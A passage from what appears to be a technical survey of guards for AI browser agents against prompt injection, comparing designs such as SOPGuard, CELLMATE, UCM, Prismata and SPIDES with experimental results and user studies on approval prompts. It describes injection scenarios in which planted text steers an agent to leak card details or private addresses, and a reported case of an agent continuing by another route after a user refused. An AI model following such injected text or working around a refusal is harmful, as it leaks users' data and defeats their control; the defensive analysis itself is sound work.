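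The guard is the last of three layers. The first checks for text that a page hides from the user, such as transparent text. The second is a cloud-based model that checks for manipulation and plans the agent's actions. Lan and Kaul, of eBay, generated 1,000 samples, of which about 678 were attacks and the rest ordinary tasks. They then added the layers one at a time.

| Layers running | Attacks that got through | Average time |
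|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – |
| Hidden-text check | 86.9% | 0.06 ms |
| Hidden-text check and cloud model | 39.2% | 288 ms |
| All three | 0.88% | About 517 ms |

The Origin Guard stopped 259 of the roughly 265 attacks that had passed the first two layers. This is strong evidence that a fixed rule can catch attacks that a model misses, at least when the model is Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. But Lan and Kaul never ran the Origin Guard alone, so the experiment does not show whether the other layers are necessary. Many of the attacks also asked for requests that obviously change state, which this rule is designed to block.

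The percentages are not comparable with the attack success rates of real agents. The 100% baseline means that nothing intercepts the attacks when there is no filter, but a real agent would have ignored some of them even without a guard.

Lan and Kaul report an average of 949 milliseconds for the third layer, but this includes waiting for the cloud model's plan, so the timing figures don't isolate the guard either. Comparing a domain and a request type with a short list should take very little time. False alarms reduced usefulness on 1.7% of the ordinary tasks, or about five of them. Lan and Kaul did not measure how many full browsing tasks an agent would complete.

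The guard's weak point is that it relies on a model to decide whether a task is read-only. Lan and Kaul tried 300 further attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, and two succeeded. In both, harmful instructions in polite business language led the system to treat the task as one that could make changes, so the guard allowed the request, as it was designed to. CELLMATE avoids this problem by fixing the permissions before the agent reads a page, and the Origin Guard could do the same.

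Some of the 300 attacks tried to leak data by writing it into the address of a GET request to an allowed site. None succeeded, partly because the guard blocks addresses with added parameters during read-only tasks. As described, that rule would also block many ordinary searches, since search engines usually put the query in the address.

The Origin Guard may also fail to intercept some requests, and interception is one of the three things that any guard's guarantee requires. It wraps two functions that a page's scripts use to send requests, but browsers submit ordinary forms and load images without those functions. The guard also checks the agent's plan in advance, though a plan to click a button may not show what request the click will cause. CELLMATE covers more of these routes because it intercepts HTTP requests.

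### The shop and the form

Suppose again that a user asks an agent to check an order at a shop and then fill in a form on another site, where injected text contains a request for the card details. Both sites are relevant to the task, so Chrome's gating function should admit both, with the form's origin in the writable set. The agent may then read the card details at the shop and type them into the form. The origin sets would stop it from sending them to a third site, but the attacker doesn't need one. The Critic might detect that the user never asked to share a card number, but that depends on a model's judgement.

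Starting a new session for the form would prevent the leak if the browser also cleared the agent's history, but the agent then could not copy the delivery address into the form when the user wanted it to.

CELLMATE would allow the leak as well. The user's task requires permission to view the order and submit the form, and the theft uses those same two actions. A policy could refuse any submission containing a card number, but CELLMATE normally relies on a site's own developers to describe its requests and write its policies, and here the site's owner may be the attacker. Meng and colleagues accept that without a suitable policy, the only remaining defense is the model's own resistance. The Origin Guard would also allow the leak, because both sites would be on its list and filling in a form is not a read-only task.

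These guards work better against attacks that need something outside the user's task. The table compares the form with the attack that Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated on Comet, and with a passive violation in which the form's page displays the shop's order page in a frame. In the passive case, the user has not asked the agent to visit the shop. The entries are inferred from the guards' designs because nobody has run these tests.

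| Situation | Chrome's full origin sets | CELLMATE | Origin Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Reddit comment sends the agent to the user's Gmail | Stopped, if the gating model judges Gmail irrelevant | Stopped | Stopped, if Gmail is not on the task's list |
| The agent copies the framed order page into the form | Stopped, because the frame is hidden | Probably stopped, because the frame does not load | Missed |
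| Text on the form requests the card details | Missed, unless the Critic objects | Missed | Missed |

The same gap exists within a single site. In the GitLab test, the user wanted the agent to post a short comment on an issue, and the selected policies allowed it to read and write issues. An attacker could inject text instructing the agent to open a confidential issue and paste its contents into the public comment. The policies permit both actions, and the data never leaves GitLab's origin. Even the narrower permissions that Christodorescu and colleagues proposed for such a task would let the agent post content the user didn't want on the intended issue. Meng and colleagues state that CELLMATE does not examine what a permitted comment contains or track whether untrusted text led the agent to write it.

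## SOPGuard: tracking where the agent's data came from

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, records the origin of everything the agent reads. If the agent then tries to type text from one origin into a page from another, SOPGuard pauses the action and asks the user. A guard that limits which sites an agent can visit cannot protect the card details in the example of the shop and the form, because the user needs both sites.

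### Labels, unions and the check

SOPGuard keeps a label database alongside the agent's interaction history. Each piece of data has an entry with four parts:

(id, d, O, J)

Here id is a unique identifier, d is the content, O is the set of origins the content came from, and J lists the earlier entries the agent derived it from.

The agent reads pages through a few browser tools, such as one that takes a snapshot. Each time it uses one, code works out the page's origin from its URL and stores the tool's output with that single origin in O and nothing in J.

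The agent also produces text of its own, such as a summary or an average. After each response, a model picks out any new data and lists the earlier entries it depends on. Code then gives the new item all the origins of those entries. If it depends on entries 1 and 2, its origin set is

O = O₁ ∪ O₂

An item that depends on nothing in the database gets an empty set.

Suppose the user has checked the order at the shop, looked at a flight booking on an airline's site and opened the form. The database might then contain these entries, with each origin shortened to a name:

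| id | Content (d) | Origins (O) | Derived from (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop's order page | {shop} | ∅ |
| 2 | The airline's booking page | {airline} | ∅ |
| 3 | The page with the form | {form} | ∅ |
| 4 | The card details | {shop} | {1} |
| 5 | "Your parcel arrives while you are in Lisbon." | {shop, airline} | {1, 2} |

The check runs when the agent uses a tool that enters text. Let Oₓ be the origins of the text and o(k) the origin of the page that will receive it. SOPGuard pauses the action if

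there is an origin o in Oₓ such that o ≠ o(k).

When the agent tries to type the card details into the form, Oₓ is {shop} and o(k) is the form's origin. These differ, so SOPGuard pauses. If the agent typed the same details into the shop's own checkout page, the origins would match and the action would go ahead.

The sentence about the parcel has two origins and the page that receives it has only one, so at least one origin will always differ. SOPGuard will therefore pause wherever the agent types the sentence, even on the airline's own site. The same applies to any text that combines data from several sites, such as a comparison of laptop prices.

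During a pause, a pop-up warns that the action would write data from one origin into another and names the origins. The user clicks Approve or Deny. Wang and colleagues chose to ask the user instead of blocking every such transfer, because users want some of them.

The check misses some transfers. The database records what the agent reads on web pages, but not what the user types into the chat. If the user had given the agent the card number directly, the number would have no recorded origin, and the agent could enter it in the form without a pause. Wang and colleagues describe the check only for tools that enter text, so it would probably also miss data sent in a web address or revealed by a ticked box.

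### Where a model decides

Fixed code reads the origin from an address, forms the union and compares the result with the destination, but the agent's own model supplies the list of dependencies, J. If the text the agent is about to type has no matching entry, SOPGuard prompts the model to identify which entries the text came from. The entry for a page holds everything the reading tool returned, and an agent rarely types all of that into a field, so most of the labels that matter probably depend on the model's judgement.

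Code could track origins without a model by labeling every new text with the origins of all the pages the agent has read so far. Wang and colleagues rejected this because label creep would cause too many false alarms, so they gave up some certainty to make the guard usable.

To measure how well the model infers dependencies, they had the agent read pages from 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 origins and then carry out three requests in a row. Each request produced a new result, and later requests could build on earlier results. Human annotators recorded the origins that each result really came from. The researchers then compared the true set O with the model's set O′ using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of origins in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

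|O ∩ O′| / |O ∪ O′|

A perfect answer scores 1. If the model gave the sentence about the parcel only the label {shop}, the score would be 1/2.

In 100 test cases for each number of origins, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 always averaged at least 0.955, and o3 scored 1.000 with two, four and six origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini stayed above 0.9 with up to eight origins. The baseline that labels everything scored poorly throughout. It would score 0.1, for example, for a result that came from one of ten sites.

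Even an average as high as 0.955 could mean that the model missed one of two origins in 9 results out of 100 and got the rest right. The Jaccard coefficient also treats missing and extra origins alike, although a missing origin can let a leak through and an extra one only causes an unnecessary pause. Many missing origins do no harm. If the model labelled the sentence about the parcel {airline} and the agent typed it into the form, SOPGuard would still pause. An error is dangerous when the set is empty or contains only the destination, and the Jaccard scores do not show how often that happens.

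An attacker who controls the destination page could try to cause this error on purpose. Wang and colleagues tested such attacks on 100 randomly chosen cases from SOPBench. Hand-written attacks hardly raised the violation rate. Attacks that a program refined over many rounds raised it slightly, but they needed far more attempts than the same method needs against the original target. These attacks are harder because the attacker has to make the agent leak the data and also mislead the labelling. The attacker may also be unable to influence the label. If the agent listed the card details while still at the shop, entry 4 existed before the agent opened the attacker's form.

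These results are good for a step that relies on a model, but they come from the guard's designers, and adaptive attacks have defeated many other defences of this kind. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. They did not test an attacker who controls a page the agent reads earlier in the task, while it is producing the intermediate results that later labels depend on. They also warn that the guard may work less well with smaller models, which are more likely to get the dependencies wrong.

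### What zero violations means

With SOPGuard running, BrowserOS's violation rate on SOPBench fell to 0.00 for hand-written injections, refined injections and the pages that displayed another site in an embedded frame.

However, Wang and colleagues do not count a transfer as a violation if the user approved it. A user who clicked Approve every time would have a violation rate of zero and would still lose the card details. SOPGuard paused the leaks in the benchmark, which none of the detectors or written warnings tested so far has done reliably, but the result does not show how many of those leaks a real user would have stopped.

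The result for embedded frames is also hard to reconcile with the published design. Each reading tool is supposed to record the origin of the current page, which is still the form's page when that page displays the shop's order page in a frame. If SOPGuard gave everything in the snapshot the form's origin, its check would find no difference in origin and would let the order details through. SOPGuard did stop these leaks, so the implementation presumably labels the contents of frames separately, but the paper does not explain how.

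### Did the guard cost any usefulness?

Wang and colleagues ran BrowserOS with and without SOPGuard on three general tests of browser agents and on 100 harmless SOPBench tasks involving pages from different origins. Scores range from 0 to 1, and each is the average of five runs.

| Test | GPT-5.4-mini, without → with | o3, without → with | GPT-5.4, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 0.175 → 0.175 | 0.278 → 0.272 | 0.328 → 0.324 |
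| WebArena-Infinity Hard | 0.160 → 0.164 | 0.400 → 0.412 | 0.220 → 0.212 |
| REAL | 0.156 → 0.156 | 0.534 → 0.528 | 0.156 → 0.167 |
| SOPBench, harmless tasks | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 |

The differences are small and go in both directions. None was statistically significant in a paired t-test, and the researchers conclude that SOPGuard does not reduce usefulness. But a test with five pairs of runs can easily miss a real loss. For GPT-5.4 on WebArena-Infinity Hard, the reported p-value of 0.374 implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.030 to a rise of 0.014. With a fall of 0.030 from a score of 0.220, the agent would lose about one success in seven. To show that the guard makes no practical difference, the researchers would have had to set a largest acceptable loss and rule out anything bigger.

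GPT-5.4 scored only between 0.156 and 0.328 on the three general tests, which makes any performance loss from SOPGuard harder to detect, because a guard cannot cause a failure on a task that the agent would fail anyway. The tests also measure general browsing, so many of their tasks may never cause SOPGuard to pause.

The SOPBench tasks involve several origins, but they were easy enough for the agent to complete all of them with every model. Any task that triggers a pause needs somebody to click Approve, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many pop-ups appeared or how they handled them. Outside tests suggest that pop-ups are common in this kind of work. Zverev and colleagues found that SOPGuard paused for approval in all 25 runs of a harmless task in which the agent had to carry a product name from one site to another.

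The loss is therefore probably small for work on a single site, but for work across sites it depends on how often the guard interrupts and whether the user is there to answer.

### Time and money

SOPGuard increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%, or 1.2 to 4.6 seconds per task. The increase was statistically significant for every model and test. It was above 5% for all three models on the SOPBench tasks, which are short and involve more than one site.

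On SOPBench the guard added only 1.8 to 3.2 seconds, barely enough to notice a pop-up and read two site names, so these figures can't include much time for a person to think. When a real user has to answer, the wait could easily be longer than the time all the labelling takes.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the additional calls to the model cost money but do not say how much. The cost could be substantial because each call includes the label database, which contains the text of every page the agent has read. If the database held 20,000 tokens, three calls would cost about 48 cents at Fable 5.2's price, and a call after each of 20 steps would cost $3.20. A written warning would cost about three cents. The small increase in running time suggests that the guard made few calls per task, and reusing text the model has already processed could lower the price. Wang and colleagues suggest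 running the guard on an open-weight model, although small models make more labelling errors.

### How people respond to browser warnings

After SOPGuard pauses an action, the user clicks to choose whether the data leaves. Security researchers have studied this kind of decision for about twenty years.

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) asked 67 customers of one bank to log in several times and look up details such as their last transaction. Each of the last three logins included a more obvious sign that the connection was not safe. The researchers first removed the browser's signs of an encrypted connection, and all 63 people with usable results entered their passwords. Next they removed a personal image that the bank told customers to look for before logging in, and 58 of 60 still entered their passwords. Finally, they replaced the login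 page with a full-page warning that advised people to leave, and 30 of 57 went past it and logged in.

Of the 22 participants who used their own bank accounts, 8 continued past the full-page warning, compared with 22 of the 35 who played a role with a made-up account. The numbers are small and nearly all the participants were students, but the gap is a reason to suspect that studies with made-up accounts overstate how careless people are.

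A well-designed warning can work very well. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) had 60 people buy cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards, then sent them emails that imitated those companies and linked to fake login pages. The participants saw different warnings depending on their browser.

| Warning | Participants | Entered their details on a fake page |
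|---|---|---|
| Firefox, blocked the page until the user chose | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, blocked the page until the user chose | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, small box beside the page | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The small box worked no better than having no box. Six of the ten people who could have seen it missed it at least once because they were looking at the keyboard or the login field. SOPGuard's pop-up avoids this problem by stopping the action until the user answers.

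The two blocking warnings differed mainly in how familiar they looked. Half of the Internet Explorer users recognised theirs, which resembled a common warning about expired certificates, but only four of the 20 Firefox users did. People who recognised a warning were less likely to read it and more likely to ignore it. "Oh, I always ignore those", one participant explained. Participants were tested on the browsers they already used, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but familiarity is a plausible explanation.

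On this point SOPGuard resembles Internet Explorer more than Firefox, which showed its warning only for pages on a list of known fakes. SOPGuard shows the same pop-up for every cross-origin transfer it detects, most of which will be harmless. After approving twenty harmless transfers, a user will expect the next one to be harmless too.

### How often people approve what agents ask

Recent studies of AI agents show the same habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the largest of them, justifies the company's decision to replace most approvals in its coding agent with a model that reviews each action, so Anthropic has an interest in the result. Users had been approving 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone proves little, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. They seem to read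 a plan more carefully than a request to run one command.

The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the drop over a session, because the testers had equally little at stake at the beginning.

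People without a technical background refused more often in a simulation of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through an imaginary day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse each action allowed 40.3% of the unrequested ones (96 of 238). Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it read private messages and seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

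Yan also let 35 participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and later approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They were interrupted less often than participants who reviewed every action, but they were not more careful. Part of the difference in approval rates may reflect who saw which request, because participants who had chosen "never" for a category were not asked about it again. Even so, the group with standing rules approved each of the seven actions more often than the group that reviewed everything.

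Many users avoid the decision altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the review step contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and 31 involved approval requests that did not explain what the action would do.

Refusing a request does not always stop the agent either. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, watched the agent continue by another route, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. SOPGuard would also check a second attempt to type the card details. But if the agent had reworded the text, the model might have to infer its origins again, and the user would see another pop-up.

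### What the pop-up should show

Suppose the user wants the agent to copy the delivery address from the shop into the form. SOPGuard pauses and shows a pop-up naming the shop and the form, and the user approves. The agent then follows the injected text and tries to enter the card details. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the pop-up would name the same two origins again, with nothing to distinguish this theft from the transfer the user wanted.

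More information in an agent's request could help users judge it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests. Half of the requests were harmful, and some of these looked harmless by themselves. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name, but it built the file from the raw invoices. Twenty volunteers used each of four versions of the requests.

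| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
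| The same facts, arranged to show what the data was made from | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

Harmful approvals fell by more than half from the shortest version to the fullest, while legitimate approvals fell only slightly. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of arranging them better is uncertain, since the adjusted difference between the last two versions was 7.9 percentage points and the 95% interval included zero. The participants were unpaid volunteers making decisions about someone else's fictional data, and 12 decisions are too few to show what happens after weeks of use.

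SOPGuard already stores much of what the fuller versions displayed. Its entry for the card details includes the text and a link to the order page, so the pop-up could read "card number, from your order at the shop, into a field on this form". This would clearly distinguish the card number from the address. But SOPGuard gets the link from the agent's model, while Hossain and colleagues took their facts from a recorder that keeps the ancestry of every input and never relies on the agent's own account. If an attacker misled the model, SOPGuard's pop-up could show the wrong source or not appear at all.

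Reading more also takes longer. Decisions in this study took a median of 16 to 39 seconds, and BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 finished an entire SOPBench task in about 36 seconds with the guard on. One careful approval could double the task's duration, far more than the 5.6% SOPGuard itself added.

### What a pause is worth

Without SOPGuard, the agent silently sends the card details from the shop to another site, and the user may never learn where they went. Pausing for approval gives the user a chance to stop the transfer. A user who wrongly approves it has at least seen the name of the receiving site and can still cancel the card.

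A rough calculation gives an idea of the benefit. Without the guard, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data to Google Forms in 98% of runs. If SOPGuard paused all of these and users approved harmful requests at the rates found in the studies, the share of runs in which data still leaked would be:

| Assumed share of harmful requests approved | Runs that still leak data |
|---|---|
| 86.4%, as among Anthropic's testers | 85% |
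| 55.0%, as with the short description | 54% |
| 24.2%, as with the fullest version | 24% |

None of these studies used SOPGuard's pop-up, and real users with their own card details at stake might refuse more often. Even so, the range is wide enough to matter more than the small labelling errors. With the same code and labels, the guard might stop most leaks or hardly any, depending on the user and the wording of the request.

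The guard also helps only while people leave it on and keep reading its requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. SOPGuard offers only Approve and Deny, so its users would probably want a similar shortcut. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a study of data sharing with an imaginary assistant, participants often granted more or less access than a task needed. According to Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*, about 95% of them allowed automatic sharing at least once. Most still chose "share always" when the assistant mistakenly brought in data that did not belong in the task, though the share fell from roughly 83% to 74%.

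An "always allow" shortcut in SOPGuard would be risky if it stored only the two origins. A user who chose it when the agent copied the delivery address would also have approved the theft of the card details. A shortcut limited to one kind of data, such as the address, would be safer, but the guard would then need to recognise kinds of data as well as origins.

Another option is to ask less often and have code block the clearest cases. Hossain and colleagues tested their recorder as an automatic blocker. It detected 89.2% of 120 harmful steps, and for one agent it reduced the share of harmful actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. This design requires the user to state limits in advance, such as "summary totals only". Few people would think to tell a browser agent not to enter their card number in a form, but a developer could include a rule like that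 by default.

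## Guards that label and hide content within a page

On a social network, a user's private recovery address and public profile have the same origin. In October 2026, Zverev and colleagues tested an attack in which a direct message got the agent to copy the recovery address into the profile. With SOPGuard enabled, the agent published the address in all 25 runs. SOPGuard never paused, because the data stayed within one origin.

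The researchers pair this attack with a harmless task in which a user wants to know whether a discount on a speaker is genuine. The agent takes the product's name from a deals site and looks up the regular price on a shopping search engine. SOPGuard paused in all 25 runs and requested 33 approvals in total. Zverev and colleagues conclude that keeping origins apart is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect users. Long before browser agents existed, Yang, Stefan and colleagues made the related argument in *Toward Principled Browser Security* that information-flow control subsumes the same-origin policy.

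The social network case is hard to address because many sites mix private and public content. The price comparison shows only that SOPGuard's rule requires approval too often. Sharing a product name is harmless because the name is public, but a page's origin doesn't indicate which content is public, so a guard that checks only origins can't skip the approval. Several research groups have therefore built guards that label parts of a page and hide some of them from the agent.

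### Planners that never read the page

These guards build on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split the agent into two models. A planner chooses actions without reading untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools, so an injection can make it give a wrong answer but cannot make it act.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems of this kind. In CaMeL, the planner writes a complete program before the agent reads anything, and an interpreter runs it. FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), calls the planner once per step and hides untrusted results from it. FIDES also labels data for integrity and confidentiality and checks the labels before each action.

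Both systems suit tools with a clear meaning, such as one that sends an email to a named person, but are less suited to clicks, which have no fixed meaning. The planner also can't see the screen, so Foerster and colleagues had it prepare a branch for everything the screen might show. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for the email and banking tasks in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the design reached at most 57% of the performance of leading models without it.

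A fixed plan stops an attacker from adding steps, but the attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes. For example, most plans include a step for closing cookie notices, and an advertisement that imitates a cookie notice can use that step to send the agent to another site. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested 74 such attacks in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. The attacks succeeded almost as often against an agent with a fixed plan (87.8%) as against an ordinary one (90.5%).

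Zingrillo and colleagues then built COBRA, in which the planner also writes limits for each branch, such as the sites it may contact and the values it may send. Code checks every outgoing request against those limits, using a modified version of CELLMATE's request filter. None of the attacks succeeded against COBRA, and the agent still completed 97% of ordinary tasks. Across four other benchmarks, COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. The finer limits require a description of each site's requests, without which COBRA can only restrict the agent to a list of sites.

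### Hiding what strangers wrote

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents UCM, a guard that replaces risky content, such as reviews, comments and advertisements, with placeholders. The agent still sees the menus, the layout and anything the site's owner wrote, so it can choose its next step as usual.

If the agent needs information from a hidden part of the page, it sends a question to a quarantined model and specifies the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date, or one item from a list of up to ten. Code rejects anything else. For example, a hidden review could contain instructions to visit another site, but the quarantined model cannot pass them on if it can only answer with a number.

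The site's owner decides what to hide by labelling page elements. Nikolić and colleagues labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand and needed only 15 to 30 rules per site. The guard enforces those labels in code, and the only model judgement involved is in the quarantined model's answers.

On 100 tasks across ten websites built for the study, the agents completed about as many tasks with UCM as without it. The median cost rose by a factor of 1.05 to 1.84, depending on the model and the kind of task. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, possibly because the agent had less clutter to read. On GitLab, the agent could not complete four of 41 kinds of task because they needed free text, such as a contributor's name. It could complete them once the quarantined model was allowed to return text that the user had approved.

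The researchers also compared UCM with a written warning, using Claude Sonnet 4 and strengthened attacks on GitLab. The agent completed every ordinary task with no defence, with the warning and with UCM. The researchers then repeated the attacks with one wrong label, which exposed the text containing the injection.

| Defence | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Written warning | 8% |
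| UCM | 0% |
| UCM with one wrong label | 6% |

The attacks had only 12 goals, so the difference between 17% and 8% is about one attack. The last row matters more because it shows that one labelling error in the wrong place made a guarantee roughly as protective as a warning.

UCM also does not guarantee that the quarantined model's answers are true. Suppose the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are hidden, so the agent asks the quarantined model whether each one is "dotfiles". An attacker who gets the model to answer yes for the wrong project can have the agent invite the colleague there, because the code accepts any answer of the right type.

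### Prismata: trust levels from a model

Few sites have labels of this kind today. Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, do without them by having language models assign the trust levels, which code then enforces. The models make three judgements:

- From the user's request alone, a model decides which kinds of content the task needs, such as customer reviews.
- For each button, link and field, a model decides whether the task requires it. The model sees only that element and the elements that enclose it.
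- A model works inwards from the outermost element of the page and decides who supplied each part: the site's developer, a user, a marketplace seller or an outside party such as an advertiser. It labels each part before it sees what is inside, and no part can be more trusted than the one that encloses it.

Code then removes content the task does not need, makes other untrusted content read-only and rejects any action on a disabled element.

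The narrow view protects the labelling itself, because the model that judges an "account settings" button reads only the path to that button, which rarely includes a malicious review. Villa and colleagues examined 90,408 paths to untrusted content on real pages. Only 1.2% contained something the agent could click or fill in. In all but 94 of those cases (about 0.1% of all paths), a cue such as a "Reviews" heading came first, so the model could assign the label before it read the untrusted text. Language models did most of this counting, so the figures contain some error.

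In tests on copies of working websites, Prismata cut the average success rate of three kinds of malicious pop-up from 85.5% to 0.7%. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the pop-up. Prismata also reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks by about a ninth, from 29.9% to 26.6%. When pop-ups were present, it raised task completion from 4.5% to 23.0% because the agent no longer saw them.

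Prismata is well suited to blocking these attacks because hardly any task needs a pop-up advertisement, so the guard can remove it. But if the user wants the best-reviewed product, the agent has to read the reviews, and an injection in one of them reaches the model. Prismata then limits what the agent can click, but Villa and colleagues acknowledge that the injection can still cause harm through actions the task requires.

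They also compared the labels with those of an expert, who spent about an hour on each of 20 pages. Of the elements that GPT-5.4-nano's labels left available to the agent, 98.7% were also available under the expert's. Its labels blocked about 17% of the elements the expert allowed. The researchers point out that labels with high average accuracy can still include a mistake on a crucial element, the kind of mistake that hurt UCM.

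When caching was used, 20 tasks cost $1.62 with Prismata and $1.11 without it. Time spent on model requests rose about two and a half times, although some of these requests run in parallel.

UCM and Prismata both assume the site's owner is honest. In the example of the shop and the form, the form's owner wrote the injected text, so both guards would treat it as the site's own content and show it to the agent. Neither guard records that the card details are private.

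### SPIDES: labels for trust and for readers

SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues built, handles both problems. The user keeps a list of origins whose operators they trust. SPIDES treats content from all other origins as untrusted, whatever labels the pages carry. It also treats that content as public, which assumes the user has accounts only on trusted sites.

Operators of trusted sites add two labels to elements in their pages. The integrity label is Trusted if the operator can vouch for the content and Untrusted otherwise. The reader label is the set of parties who may receive the content, namely the user and particular origins. The shop in the example would mark customers' reviews as Untrusted and limit the card details to the readers {user, shop}. An element without a label takes the label of the nearest enclosing element that has one. If no enclosing element has one, SPIDES treats the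 content as trusted and public.

The harness also keeps a label (I, R) for the agent's context, meaning everything the model has seen so far. I is the integrity of the context, and R is the set of readers allowed to receive all of it. At the start, I is Trusted and R is Public, which contains the user and every origin. SPIDES hides an element with the label (i, r) if

(I = Trusted and i = Untrusted) or R ⊈ r.

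The guard hides any content that would make the context less trusted or reduce the set of permitted readers. The agent sees a variable such as [var_3] instead. It can type the variable into a page without reading the content, or pass it to a quarantined model, whose answer becomes another hidden variable.

The agent can also reveal the variable. If the content is Untrusted, the context's I becomes Untrusted, and R becomes R ∩ r. The context label can only tighten, as in any cautious scheme, but SPIDES limits label creep by hiding content, which delays the tightening until the agent needs to read it.

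Before each action runs, code checks it against one or both of two policies. Let o be the origin the action targets, and let r₁, r₂, … be the reader sets of the variables in the action.

- **Trusted Action** holds if I = Trusted and every variable in the action is Trusted.
- **Permitted Flow** holds if o ∈ R ∩ r₁ ∩ r₂ ∩ …

The required policy depends on what the browser tool can do:

| Kind of action | Required policy |
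|---|---|
| Reading the page, listing tabs or checking past network requests | None |
| Opening a page, clicking, pressing a key or submitting text on a trusted site | Trusted Action |
| The same actions on an untrusted site | Trusted Action or Permitted Flow |
| Filling in a field or choosing an option on any site, without submitting | Trusted Action or Permitted Flow |
| Running code in the browser | Always blocked |

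A click on a trusted site may use the user's account, for instance to place an order. SPIDES cannot reliably detect whether the user is logged in, so it treats the user as logged in and requires Trusted Action. On an untrusted site the user has no account, so the main risk is leaking private data. If an action fails its policy, SPIDES asks the user.

Code applies the labels, combines them and checks the policies. The model chooses only which variables to reveal and which actions to attempt. A bad choice leads to more approval requests, but the code still checks every action.

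### The card details under SPIDES

Suppose the shop is on the user's trusted list and the form's site is not. The user has asked the agent to check the order and then fill in the form.

| Step | Context label afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the order page | (Trusted, Public) | The card details appear as [var_3] |
| The agent reads the form | (Trusted, Public) | SPIDES hides all the form's text |
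| The agent reveals the text to see what the fields are for | (Untrusted, Public) | The injected instructions reach the model |
| The agent tries to type [var_3] into the form | (Untrusted, Public) | SPIDES pauses and asks the user |

Trusted Action fails at the last step because the context is Untrusted. Permitted Flow fails because Public ∩ {user, shop} = {user, shop}, which does not include the form's origin. Neither result depends on how persuasive the injected text is.

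If the user had typed a name into the chat, the agent could enter it without pausing, because Zverev and colleagues label the user's request as trusted and public. This is convenient for a name, but SPIDES would let a card number through in the same way, which is risky.

The delivery address has the same readers as the card details, so the agent would need approval to type it into the form, even if the user wanted that. If the agent had revealed the address first, R would shrink to {user, shop}, and every later action on the form's site would need approval, including typing "yes".

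In the social network case, Permitted Flow allows the agent to type the recovery address into the profile, because both belong to the same origin. But publishing it takes a click on "Save changes", which requires Trusted Action. The direct message has made the context Untrusted, so SPIDES blocks the click. It prevented the leak in all 25 runs.

SPIDES is weaker than SOPGuard against some leaks that happen without an attacker. It allows typing when either of its two policies is satisfied, so an agent with a trusted context may send private data to anyone. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies the same two policies to an agent that runs commands, explains that data may go to an unauthorised reader only if no attacker could have influenced the decision to send it. This rule, called robust declassification, lets the user's own request override the reader labels, but the code cannot distinguish a disclosure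 the user requested from one made by mistake.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which such a mistake matters. Alex asks an agent to answer two emails, one from Priya with early sales figures and one from Marco, who is not supposed to have them. Only Alex may read a reply based on both emails, so a guard that required Permitted Flow would not let the agent send it to Marco without asking. A guard that accepted either policy would let the agent send it if both emails counted as trusted. Similarly, an agent that misread a form on a trusted site could type the card details into it and submit them. SPIDES would not pause, but SOPGuard would if its model traced the details to the shop.

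### MicroNet

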